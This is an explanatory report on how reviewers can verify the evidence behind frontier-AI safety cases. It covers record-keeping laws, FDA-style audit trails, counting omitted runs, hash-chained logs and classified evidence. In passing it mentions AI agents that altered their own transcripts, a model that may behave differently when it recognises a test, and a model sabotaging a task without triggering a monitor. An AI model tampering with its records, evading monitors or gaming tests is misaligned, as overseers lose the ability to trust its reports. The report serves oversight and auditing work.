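*Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested each model, including the evaluation results, and to give this documentation to the authorities on request. *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents, such as the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data and the computing power used. Article 53 sets no retention period, but *Article 54* requires developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep a copy for 10 years.

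The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to send the Commission's AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding a model's systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

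The American state laws require less. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets developers redact the safety documents they publish but makes them keep the redacted information for five years. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, has the same rule and no other retention duty. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a duty to keep the unredacted reports of the annual audits it requires from 2028.

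| Law | What the developer must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Technical documentation on design, training, data, computing power and evaluation results | 10 years after the model goes on the market, for the EU representative's copy |
| EU Code of Practice | Detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safety mitigations | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market |
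| | Information about serious incidents | At least 5 years |
| | Key decisions in assessing and reducing systemic risk | No clear period |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years |
| California's SB 53 | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years |
| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027 | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years |
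| | The unredacted audit report | As long as a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years |

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to keep documentation about their safety protocols for five years and audit reports for the life of the model plus five years, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Neither requirement is in the final version, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

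The main gap in all these laws is that none expressly requires a developer to keep raw evidence, such as training logs, checkpoints, full test transcripts, abandoned tests or drafts of its safety case. The American redaction rule covers only information removed from a document before its publication. The European rules mostly require descriptions, which a developer can write without keeping the records they describe. The five random samples in the Code are real evidence, but if 10% of a test's transcripts were faulty, a sample of five would include a faulty one only 41% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, and a developer that wanted to be able to provide it would have to keep the rest.

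All three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A score that leaves out the bad runs might well be misleading, but proving it would require the missing runs. Illinois gives auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, but they can't examine materials the developer has already deleted. New York's new oversight office can add reporting requirements, so it could make developers start counting the runs they do for each score and publish the number.

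Even where the law requires logs, it may not require them for long enough. Article 19 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That rule doesn't normally cover a developer's tests of its own general-purpose model, but the period is a useful comparison. In August 2026, Anthropic's staff found the fourth of its real-world break-ins, which had happened in January. A company that deleted its logs after six months would never have found it. The Code warns that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of it.

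Developers could reasonably object to keeping raw records of customers' conversations, which are enormous and full of private information, but the objection is weak for test records. If the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched this year averaged 50,000 tokens, at about four bytes each, they would take up roughly 100 terabytes, as much as eight full checkpoints of a model with a trillion weights. A sensible rule would be to keep every test transcript cited in a safety case, and every other run of the same tests, for as long as the model is in use plus five years. Checkpoints are too large for that, so the developer could keep a selection.

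### How FDA inspectors check raw data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a much stricter rule. A drug company's laboratory records must include complete data from all the tests needed to show that a drug meets its specifications, and the company must generally keep a batch's records for at least a year after the batch expires. Inspectors can therefore treat a missing test as a problem in itself.

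Suppose a tablet must contain between 95% and 105% of the dose on its label, and the company reports 98.9%. The figure comes from a chromatograph, an instrument that separates a sample's ingredients and draws a peak for each one. Software calculates the amount of each ingredient from the area under its peak. An inspector could check the result as follows.

1. Ask for the original instrument file, not a printout, and watch an analyst recalculate the result from it.
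2. Read the audit trail, the log in which the software automatically records who created, changed or deleted each file, and when. Here, it shows that somebody moved the edges of the peak at 14:10, which raised the result from 94.2% to 98.9%.
3. List every run on the instrument that day, including any in folders with names like "trial". The same sample turns up at 9:30 and 11:00, and it failed both times.
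4. Compare the times with records from other sources, such as the printouts from the weighing scales and the staff attendance register. If the analyst whose login made the 11:00 run arrived at noon, somebody else was using the account.

Each discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, but the company has to show that the explanation is true. Analysts sometimes need to adjust a peak by hand, and instruments do fail. In *United States v. Barr Laboratories* (1993), a federal court rejected the practice of retesting a drug until it passed and ignoring the failures, which the FDA calls "testing into compliance". A company can normally discard a failing result only after an investigation has traced it to a laboratory error, such as an incorrectly diluted sample.

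The FDA sums up what it expects of a record in the acronym ALCOA. The same five principles apply easily to an AI test.

| Principle | In a drug laboratory | In an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | Each analyst has a personal login, so the record shows who did the work | The log shows which person or agent launched the run, and on which checkpoint |
| Legible | Anyone can read the record for as long as the company must keep it | The reviewer can open the file and understand every field, even if the software has changed |
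| Contemporaneous | The analyst records the result when it appears | Software writes the log during the run, instead of somebody filling in a spreadsheet on Friday |
| Original | The company keeps the instrument's own file or a true copy | The company keeps the whole transcript, not a summary or filtered export |
| Accurate | The result matches what the instrument measured | The score matches what the model did in the transcript |

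Later versions of the list add that records should be complete, consistent, enduring and available. Completeness matters most for safety cases, because a hundred transcripts can each satisfy the original five principles and still mislead a reader who doesn't know that sixty others were left out. Unlike a chromatograph, an AI model may also tamper with its own records, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack altered their transcripts. The logging software should therefore run where the model under test cannot reach it.

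### Able Laboratories, Ranbaxy and Mid-Link

Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, stopped production in May 2005 and recalled every drug it made. FDA inspectors found that laboratory staff had replaced failing results with passing ones, for example by swapping samples, changing the weights used in a calculation or adjusting how the software measured peaks in the test data. The company filed for bankruptcy in July, and four former employees pleaded guilty to federal charges in 2007. Earlier inspections had missed the problem. The paper reports looked fine, and inspectors found the failing results only when they examined the electronic data.

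Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, also gave false dates. It had to test stored drugs every several months to show how long they lasted. In 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies and admitted that it had carried out some of these tests weeks or months after the dates it gave the FDA. It had run some on the same day or within a few days of one another, instead of months apart. Ranbaxy paid $500 million in a criminal fine, a forfeiture and a civil settlement. An inspector who checked only the measurements could have missed the deception, because a late test can still produce genuine results, but the dates in the instrument files would have revealed it.

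Inspection alone was not enough in this case. Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive, first contacted the FDA in 2005, eight years before the plea, and received about $48.6 million of the settlement as a whistleblower.

In a more recent case, the FDA announced in 2025 that Mid-Link Technology Testing, a Chinese laboratory that tested medical devices for other companies, had submitted falsified data, including results copied from other studies. Such copying is often visible in the numbers, because measurements on different animals or samples almost never match to the last digit. A reviewer can similarly check AI tests for transcripts or scores that recur across supposedly separate runs.

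### Consequences for a company's other data

The FDA rejected all of Mid-Link's study data, not only data from the studies with copied results, until Mid-Link dealt with the problem. The agency has had a formal policy on unreliable data in drug applications since 1991. When it finds a pattern of untrue statements that raises a serious question about a company's data, it can suspend review of the company's pending applications until somebody has established which data are reliable. The company usually has to hire an outside auditor, identify the people responsible and submit a plan to correct the problem. In February 2009 the FDA applied the policy to Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib in northern India and stopped reviewing applications that relied on the plant's data.

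This policy is stricter than assuming every other result is sound until disproved, but it doesn't treat them all as false. The reason is that whoever falsified one result could have falsified others, and the controls that failed once were probably weak throughout. The policy can also apply to a single plant. Similarly, an AI reviewer who finds that one team left out its failed runs should stop relying on that team's other numbers until somebody has traced them, but keep using results from teams that keep separate records.

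Since 2012, US law has treated a drug as adulterated if the owner of the factory where it was made delays, limits or refuses an inspection. Selling the drug is then illegal, and the government doesn't have to show that anything is physically wrong with it. This removes most of the advantage of hiding a bad record by keeping inspectors out.

Some staff destroy records anyway. In late 2022, FDA inspectors at an Intas Pharmaceuticals plant in India found plastic bags full of shredded documents and reported that an employee had poured acid over torn-up weighing records. The plant stopped production, which contributed to a serious US shortage of cisplatin, a common cancer drug. Strict enforcement causes problems for regulators too, and an agency that depends on one supplier will be tempted to overlook violations.

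If a developer refuses to produce the records behind a claim, or has deleted them after agreeing to the review, a contracted AI reviewer cannot make the model illegal to sell, but it should treat the claim as having no evidence. The published review should say so, because otherwise a developer with unfavorable records would do better by losing them than by sharing them.

### Tracing one number in a safety case

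Suppose a safety case reports that a model completed a sabotage task without setting off the monitor in 3 of 100 attempts. A reviewer could check the figure in six steps.

1. **Choose the number.** The reviewer should choose it, not the developer, and only after the developer has submitted a final version of the safety case. It is worth choosing one figure that the conclusion depends on and a second at random.
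2. **Trace it to the transcripts.** Somebody at the company runs the script that produced the figure while the reviewer watches. The script should lead to 100 identifiable runs, each with a full transcript, a score and the checkpoint used.
3. **Score some of them again.** The reviewer reads all three successes and a random sample of the failures, looking for attempts that the grader misjudged.
4. **Count every run launched.** The count must come from somewhere other than the test team's results folder. The job scheduler, which assigns work to the company's computers, has its own list of runs, and another team usually looks after it.
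5. **Explain every missing run.** The company gives a reason for each run that is on the scheduler's list but not in the result, and the reviewer checks the reasons against the logs.
6. **Compare the times.** If the report's final draft is older than some of its results, or somebody wrote the rule for excluding runs after the scores came in, the reviewer asks why.

A reviewer who traces a reported number back to the transcripts can find an invented or mistaken result, but not a run that somebody left out, because nothing in the report leads to it. To find omitted runs, the reviewer has to start from the list of launches and work forwards. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked forwards when they took random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts they came from.

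In this example, the scheduler's list shows 260 runs, not 100.

| Group of runs | Number | Undetected sabotage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in the safety case | 100 | 3 | Count |
| Crashed before the model did anything | 60 | 0 | Exclude, after checking the crash logs |
| Scored with a faulty grader, since repaired | 50 | 6 when scored again | Count |
| Labelled "pilot", with the same settings | 40 | 5 | Count |
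| Transcript missing | 10 | Unknown | Calculate the result both ways |

Excluding crashed and missing runs, the model succeeded in 14 of 190 attempts, or 7.4%. With the ten missing runs included, the rate would be 14 in 200 (7%) if none of them succeeded and 24 in 200 (12%) if all of them did. The rate was therefore between 7% and 12%, at least twice the reported 3%, before allowing for chance.

The staff in this example may not have meant to deceive anyone. They may have set aside the 50 runs because the grader really was broken, then forgotten to rescore them after the repair. Excluding pilot runs is normal in science, and would be fine here if staff had recorded which runs were pilots before seeing the results. A label added afterwards is much weaker evidence, because it is easy to misremember a run as a pilot once it has gone badly.

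The scheduler's list could be incomplete too, for example if a researcher ran some tests on a separate machine. The reviewer can compare the list with the computing bill or the number of tokens the model produced. If the service that runs the model generated 2.9 billion tokens for the test team in March and the team's transcripts contain 1.1 billion, most of the activity is missing from the transcripts. This check could miss a dozen short runs, which would hardly affect the totals, but a developer would have to falsify several teams' records to defeat it.

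### Reporting the best of five runs

Selecting which genuine results to report can distort a score as much as altering a result. Suppose a monitor really catches 80% of attacks, and staff test it five times with 50 new attacks each time.

| Run | Attacks caught | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 of 50 | 78% |
| 2 | 41 of 50 | 82% |
| 3 | 37 of 50 | 74% |
| 4 | 43 of 50 | 86% |
| 5 | 40 of 50 | 80% |
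| All five | 200 of 250 | 80% |

If the safety case reports only the fourth run, readers will think the monitor misses 14% of attacks when it actually misses 20%. The transcripts from that run are complete and unaltered, and the arithmetic is correct. This is typical, because the best of five such runs will catch about 86% of attacks on average.

The effect is worse when a decision depends on a threshold. If company policy requires a score of at least 85%, a single run of this monitor has a 19% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one of five runs passes is

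1 − (1 − 0.19)^5 ≈ 65%.

If a team keeps testing until it gets a pass, even a monitor that doesn't meet the standard will therefore usually pass. Larger tests reduce this distortion. With 1,000 attacks per run, the best of five runs would average only about 81.5%, and almost no run would reach 85%.

Staff can select favourable results without realising it. After a disappointing run, they look for something wrong with the set-up, usually find something, fix it and run the test again, but they don't look for faults after a good run. The best protection is to write down, before testing starts, how many runs there will be and what would justify excluding one, and then to report all the runs together.

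A reviewer should look for selective reporting in whichever direction makes the model seem safer, which depends on the test. In a dangerous capability test, the best attempt is the one that counts, so reporting only the worst of five attempts would understate what the model can do.

### Hash chains and outside timestamps

Counting runs works only if nobody has altered the list of runs. Developers can make alterations easy to detect with hashes, the short fingerprints that change if anybody edits a file. In a hash chain, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new record together with the previous fingerprint:

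*h*ₙ = hash(recordₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

Suppose a developer logs four runs and later deletes the second. Each run's fingerprint depends on the one before it, so the third and fourth fingerprints no longer match the remaining log. However, the developer could recalculate the chain in seconds and produce a clean log of three runs. The chain is useful only if someone else has a copy of the latest fingerprint.

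The developer should therefore send the latest fingerprint every day to an outsider, such as the reviewer or a commercial timestamping service. In 1995 a company called Surety began publishing a weekly fingerprint of its customers' documents in *The New York Times*, which made it practically impossible to change a document later without detection. A fingerprint is only a few dozen characters long and doesn't reveal what the transcripts contain, so trade secrets are no reason to refuse. If the software combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, the developer can prove that one transcript belongs to a set of a million by producing about 20 fingerprints.

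| What somebody does | Whether a chain with daily outside timestamps reveals it |
|---|---|
| Edits or deletes a logged record the next week | Yes |
| Adds a record with last month's date | Yes, because last month's fingerprints do not include it |
| Deletes a user's conversation for privacy reasons but keeps its fingerprint | The deletion is visible, but not what the conversation contained |
| Logs a false result on the right day | No |
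| Runs a test and never logs it | No |
| Keeps two logs and shows the reviewer the better one | Only if the outsider holds the fingerprints of the other one |

Outside timestamps would have exposed Ranbaxy's late tests, because the results did not exist on the dates the company gave. But they would not have caught an analyst at Able who swapped the sample before testing, because the false result would have been logged like any other.

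Unlogged runs are the harder problem for AI. One solution is to have the scheduler number runs consecutively and log each run's number, checkpoint and settings before it starts. A deleted run then leaves a gap in the numbering, and each run is logged before anyone knows whether its result will be embarrassing. Researchers could still bypass the scheduler, so the reviewer also needs to compare the log with computing use.

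### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Drug tests follow written methods and compare results with limits set in advance, so an unexplained extra run is suspicious. AI researchers, however, change their tests every week and abandon many runs for good reasons. A reviewer who treated every missing run as misconduct would waste a lot of time and lose the cooperation of staff. It makes sense to demand full records only for tests that support a safety case, starting from the day the team decides to use them that way. But the team may make that decision only after seeing the early results, so the reviewer should at least ask how many early runs there were.

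A drug company also has to keep reserve samples from its batches, which can be retested if a record looks doubtful. A saved model checkpoint is in some ways a better reserve sample, because it can be copied exactly and testing doesn't use it up. But developers have no general duty to keep checkpoints, and a model's answers can vary between runs even with the same settings. A repeat test can show that a reported rate is implausible, but it seldom shows what happened in a particular run.

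FDA inspectors have legal powers over a company and can assume they will still have them next year. Most AI reviewers depend on the developer's goodwill, so they are less likely than an inspector to find deliberate fraud and should be more cautious about ruling it out. They can still expect to find honest mistakes and data excluded out of wishful thinking, which are probably more common than fraud.

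Complete and unaltered records can still give a misleading picture of an AI model. The model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and researchers still disagree about which tests show that a model is safe. This is the biggest difference from chromatography records, because a chromatograph gives the same reading whether or not an inspector is present, and chemists agree on what the reading means.

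## Handling classified and hazardous evidence

A developer with complete, unaltered records may still be unable to show some of them to a reviewer. A transcript in which a model answers questions about nuclear weapons may contain a state secret, and a reader could learn from a virology transcript how to make a virus more dangerous. The reviewer should ask why each item is secret, because three kinds of secret need different handling.

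| | State secrets | Hazardous information | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The correct answer to a question about warhead design | A method for making a virus spread more easily, or for stealing a model's weights | The recipe for a training run |
| Harm from disclosure | Damage to national security | A reader could use it to hurt people or take the model | A competitor catches up |
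| Who can permit access | Only the government | Usually whoever holds it | The developer |
| Suitable reviewer | Someone with a security clearance and a need to know | A few trusted specialists, with or without a clearance | Anyone bound by contract and free of conflicts |

A security clearance and a confidentiality agreement with the developer can't replace each other, because the clearance doesn't stop a reviewer from joining a competitor and the agreement doesn't entitle a reviewer to read state secrets. A single transcript of a cyber test could contain a classified technique, an unpatched vulnerability and the developer's own test software. The developer should mark each restricted passage with the reason for restricting it, because otherwise the strictest rule will apply to the whole transcript.

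### Nuclear, biological and cyber evidence

Most American state secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment it exists, or "born secret". Under the Atomic Energy Act, all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, or on producing the nuclear material for them, are "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified them. This applies even if a private citizen worked the information out from public sources. In 1979 the government obtained a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so the courts never settled whether the Constitution allows such a broad rule.

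If the rule applies to text written by a model, a model could produce Restricted Data during a test even if its training data contained no secrets. Employees of the developer without a clearance might then have no right to read their own company's transcript of the test.

Scores can be secret too. Suppose a model answers 20 questions about weapon design, and an official who knows the right answers marks 12 of the model's answers correct. Anyone who saw the answers with the marks would learn 12 secrets. A reviewer without clearance could perhaps be told the total, but couldn't check the marking.

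Biological evidence is usually hazardous rather than classified. Private specialists such as SecureBio can examine it without a clearance, although governments may hold secret intelligence about what particular groups are trying to make. Cyber evidence varies more. A newly discovered vulnerability is dangerous until someone releases a patch and users install it, after which the AI developer can often publish the transcript. But a technique that an intelligence agency uses may stay classified for decades.

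### Clearance for people and premises

A person can get a security clearance only if a sponsor shows that the person's work requires it. Even then, they may see only the classified information needed for that work.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | A government agency, or a contractor whose premises are already cleared | A government department or an approved contractor |
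| Main levels | Secret and Top Secret; the Department of Energy's Q clearance covers nuclear weapons secrets | Security Check (SC) for SECRET material, Developed Vetting (DV) for TOP SECRET |
| Checks | Criminal, financial and employment records, foreign contacts and drug use; for Top Secret, also interviews with people who know the applicant | Criminal, credit and security service records; for DV, also a long interview, a closer look at finances, and referees |
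| Time | About 138 days for Secret and 249 for Top Secret (fastest 90% of cases, late 2024) | Targets of 25 days for SC and 95 for DV |
| Main exclusions | Non-citizens, with rare exceptions up to Secret | People without enough recent UK residence, normally five years for SC and ten for DV |

The National Audit Office reported in 2023 that the British vetting agency had been missing its targets. In the United States, an expert who applied for Top Secret clearance when a leading developer released one model would probably not be cleared in time to review its next two, so a review organisation has to get people cleared before it knows what they will review.

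Clearance rules exclude many suitable people, including many of the immigrants on whom AI research depends heavily. Applicants with close relatives abroad, large debts or recent drug use may also fail. Some researchers will refuse to apply because of the obligations that follow, which can limit a reviewer's ability to speak freely and so make them less useful. In the United States, for example, people with access to the most sensitive intelligence must submit relevant writing to the government before they publish it, even after they leave the job.

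Premises need clearance as well. In the United States, an agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor a company, and the government vets its senior managers and examines any foreign ownership. Britain has a similar system for contractors that hold SECRET material on their own sites. A small nonprofit evaluator with no government contract would struggle to qualify, so its cleared staff would have to work on another organization's cleared premises.

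### Nuclear testing with Anthropic

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, began testing Claude in a Top Secret environment in 2024. The model has to run inside a classified environment because classified questions cannot go to a developer's ordinary servers.

The two sides then worked on a classifier to detect conversations about making nuclear weapons. The NNSA turned its secret knowledge into a list of warning signs that Anthropic's uncleared engineers could read, and Anthropic used the list to build the classifier. In August 2025 the company reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons questions in a set of synthetic prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. In real use, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East.

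This is a good way to use secret knowledge without disclosing it. An outside reviewer could rerun the test on new prompts and count false alarms. But the reviewer could not tell whether the list covers every important route to a weapon, since that requires knowing the routes.

### The UK and US testing institutes

Government institutes can use secret knowledge in more ordinary tests. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* cites their access to national security information as a reason they can play an important role. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The institute's job advertisements have typically required basic checks for everyone and higher clearance only for some posts, which lets it employ specialists who could not pass Developed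 Vetting.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models by agreement. The James Madison Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have given it models before release since 2024, and that many other leading developers joined them in 2026. In June, however, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reported that officials including the National Cyber Director had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Companies would still submit models, but most results would stay unpublished. Senator Budd wrote to ask about the reports (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

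### The June 2026 framework

The reported instruction followed the White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before releasing it to other trusted partners, which they and the government choose together. The order says that it creates no licensing requirement, but a developer might hesitate to refuse access because, ten days after the order, the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models.

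The framework is narrower than a safety case review. It measures cyber capabilities, but not biological risk or a model's tendency to sabotage its developer's work. It offers access to models but does not mention access to training records, incident logs or staff. The thirty days of access is still longer than many private evaluators have had.

The White House finished its AI framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says that only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, will know the details. Outsiders don't know whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). If it does, the British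 institute could lose its early access.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested records on the government's AI pre-release review framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it argues that the executive branch is choosing, without any oversight from Congress or outside experts, which companies can release products. The government sent 132 pages in September, but Marcus found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed very little. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 of the remaining records it had found. Bot Mutiny describes these records in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

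| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, privileged government communications |
| A draft executive order from May, which discusses legal authority | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

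The messages show why it helps to separate the reasons for secrecy. The government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists, which sounds mostly like a trade secret. A company could agree to disclose its customers, but it couldn't waive a national security claim. The government also said it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release, which is hard to believe of the framework itself. The capability threshold may need to stay secret, but it is difficult to see how disclosing a deadline or an appeal procedure would help an enemy.

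### The RUSI taskforce's proposals

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's report comes from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Google supported the report, which draws on three workshops and advice from 39 experts. It covers private evaluators, not government ones, and examines how they can get deeper access without making a model easier to steal or misuse.

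Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access would contribute to each kind of security failure. A "high" rating means the failure would be much harder to cause without that access. The table gives some of their ratings.

| Access to | Model theft | Copying the developer's methods | Bypassing safeguards | Use for real-world harm | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Low |
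| Model internals, reading only | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Model internals, with changes | Medium | Not applicable | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Low | Medium | High |
| Test data and results | Not applicable | Medium | Medium | Low | High |

Permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk, so a reviewer who needs only to read activations should not receive permission to alter weights. Even query access carries some risk, since someone can train an imitation on a model's answers.

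The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. The low rating for test results seems wrong for some evidence. That rating rests on the idea that a developer's threat models could help attackers choose targets, but a full transcript of a successful virology test might contain instructions they could follow. Reviewers should rate such transcripts separately from scores.

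The recommended controls include

- secure computing environments from which nobody can export data
- screening of evaluators' staff, with access that depends on clearance or on the scope of the work
- logs of every session, and passwords that expire automatically
- a duty to tell the developer about a dangerous capability within a fixed number of hours.

Hurel and colleagues also want the field to agree on common names for levels of access, develop shared security standards, and update both as incidents occur. These proposals are sensible, and automatic expiry is easy enough to adopt immediately. But the report does not define how much access is adequate, so a developer could adopt every control and still show reviewers very little. It also does not explain how a private evaluator would find a sponsor for the clearances that some access might require.

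### Ways to review secret evidence

A room for classified work needs tighter security than one for reading user conversations. It has controlled entry and alarms, bans phones, and needs computers approved for classified material, because every transcript made there may be classified. Biological evidence that contains no state secrets needs only an isolated computer and a short list of readers. Requiring a security clearance for that work would exclude good virologists for little benefit.

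A review team can include both cleared and uncleared members, so that not everyone needs a clearance. Uncleared members can examine the training records and ordinary tests, and write down their questions about the classified material. Cleared members then examine that material and return with answers that an official has approved. At least two cleared members should do this, so that the rest of the team does not depend on one person's judgement. The published report should show which members saw which evidence, because an uncleared expert's signature adds no support to a finding about documents the expert never read.

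The secret details can go into a classified annex, with a public summary. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does something similar for exercises in which mock attackers test the guards at nuclear plants. It gives Congress the details and publishes a version with the number of exercises and how many exposed problems, but not how to get past the guards. A public summary of AI safety evidence could likewise give the claim, the model version, the number of tests and the overall result. As with redactions, someone who has read both versions should say whether the public one is fair.

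When even the result is secret, a cleared reviewer can attest to a conclusion. Readers learn almost nothing from a statement such as "We reviewed the nuclear evidence and found it satisfactory." A better one would be: "Three of us compared the model's answers to 60 questions with classified reference answers. Two judged that none would significantly help a weapons programme, and one disagreed about four answers. We could not test the version without safeguards." This reveals no weapon design, though an official would have to approve the numbers.

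Britain's reviews of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, show that an attestation can be unfavourable to the company under review. From 2010, Huawei ran a centre in Banbury where staff with Developed Vetting clearance examined its source code. Huawei employed them, but from 2014 an oversight board led by British officials published a yearly report. In 2018 the board announced that it could give only limited assurance about the risks to national security. One reason was that the centre could not confirm that the code it examined was the code running in British networks. An AI reviewer may similarly be unable to confirm that the tested model is the one in use. The board explained its conclusion without publishing Huawei's code or details of any vulnerability an attacker could use.

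### Secrecy and the choice of reviewers

The main objection to these arrangements is that the public has to trust people it didn't choose. The government decides who gets a clearance, and the developer often decides who sees its trade secrets, so a reviewer who needs both kinds of access must be acceptable to both. A sponsor can also end a critic's access by withdrawing sponsorship, and a developer can decline to invite an evaluator back.

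The June framework adds to this problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. Secrecy also keeps out the developer's own experts. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* notes that most staff at AI companies have no clearance, though they may be best able to spot an error in a test. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts the classified threshold with the European Union's model evaluation powers, which are published in the AI Act.

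Disclosure can also do damage. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where nobody could recall them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access the company had given a contractor. These cases support strict control of weights and passwords, but they are not evidence that publishing a review's conclusions or rules is dangerous.

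Secrecy is much easier to defend for the contents of a test than for its procedure. A government can keep its nuclear questions secret and still publish who decides, how long the decision takes, how often reviewers disagreed, how many models it has tested and how a developer can appeal.

To make the decisions themselves more independent, the Federation of American Scientists proposes outside assessment by research centres funded by the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they take no money from the developers they would assess. However, they depend on the department that contains the NSA, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would be a useful addition. It has cleared staff and regularly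 releases public versions of classified reports, and neither the NSA nor an AI company chooses its auditors.

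## Compelling disclosure by law

When a developer refuses to show a contracted reviewer its alarm log, the reviewer can do little except report the refusal. An official with legal power to compel disclosure can order the developer to hand over the log and seek a penalty if it doesn't. Financial, workplace-safety and nuclear regulators have had such powers for decades. The European Commission has had them over developers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. American law relies mostly on audits that developers arrange and incident reports that they write.

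### The parts of a compulsory power

Five questions help to show how useful a legal power to compel disclosure is for checking a safety case, since a power that sounds strong can still be of little use.

- Who may use it?
- What has to happen first? A power that requires suspicion of a breach is little help in checking a model before anything has gone wrong.
- What does it reach: existing documents, answers from staff, entry to premises, tests, or reports that nobody has written yet?
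- What protects the company and its employees?
- What happens if they refuse?

A power to demand information may not reach evidence that does not yet exist. For example, if nobody at a developer has measured how often its monitor misses an attack, a demand for documents would produce nothing, and a demand for answers would establish only that nobody knows. To get the figure, a regulator would need the power to test the monitor or to order a new report.

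The table compares seven powers. The first three come from Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority enforce.

| Power | When officials can use it | What it reaches | Main safeguards | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK financial regulators, section 165 | Whenever they reasonably need the information for their work | Documents and information from firms | Reasonable deadline; legal privilege | A court can treat it as contempt |
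| UK financial regulators, section 166 | Whenever they could demand information on the subject | A new report by an outside expert | Legal privilege | As above |
| UK financial regulators, section 168 | When circumstances suggest certain offences or breaches | Interviews and documents | Prosecutors generally cannot use compelled answers against the person who gave them | As above |
| UK workplace inspectors, Health and Safety at Work Act, section 20 | At any reasonable time, or immediately if there may be danger | Entry, documents, answers, samples, tests of equipment | Compelled answers are not evidence against the speaker; legal privilege | Criminal prosecution |
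| Ofcom, Online Safety Act | When it needs information for its online safety work; interviews require an investigation | Documents, new data, live tests, expert reports, interviews, entry | Legal privilege; notice or a warrant for entry | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher; prison for some offences |
| US bank examiners | Routinely, usually every 12 to 18 months | All the bank's affairs, with officers answering under oath | Confidential reports; protection of privilege | Fines and court orders; in some cases, loss of the bank's charter |
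| US resident nuclear inspectors | At any time | Records, premises and activities | Inspectors follow the plant's security and radiation rules | Fines, or suspension of the operating licence |

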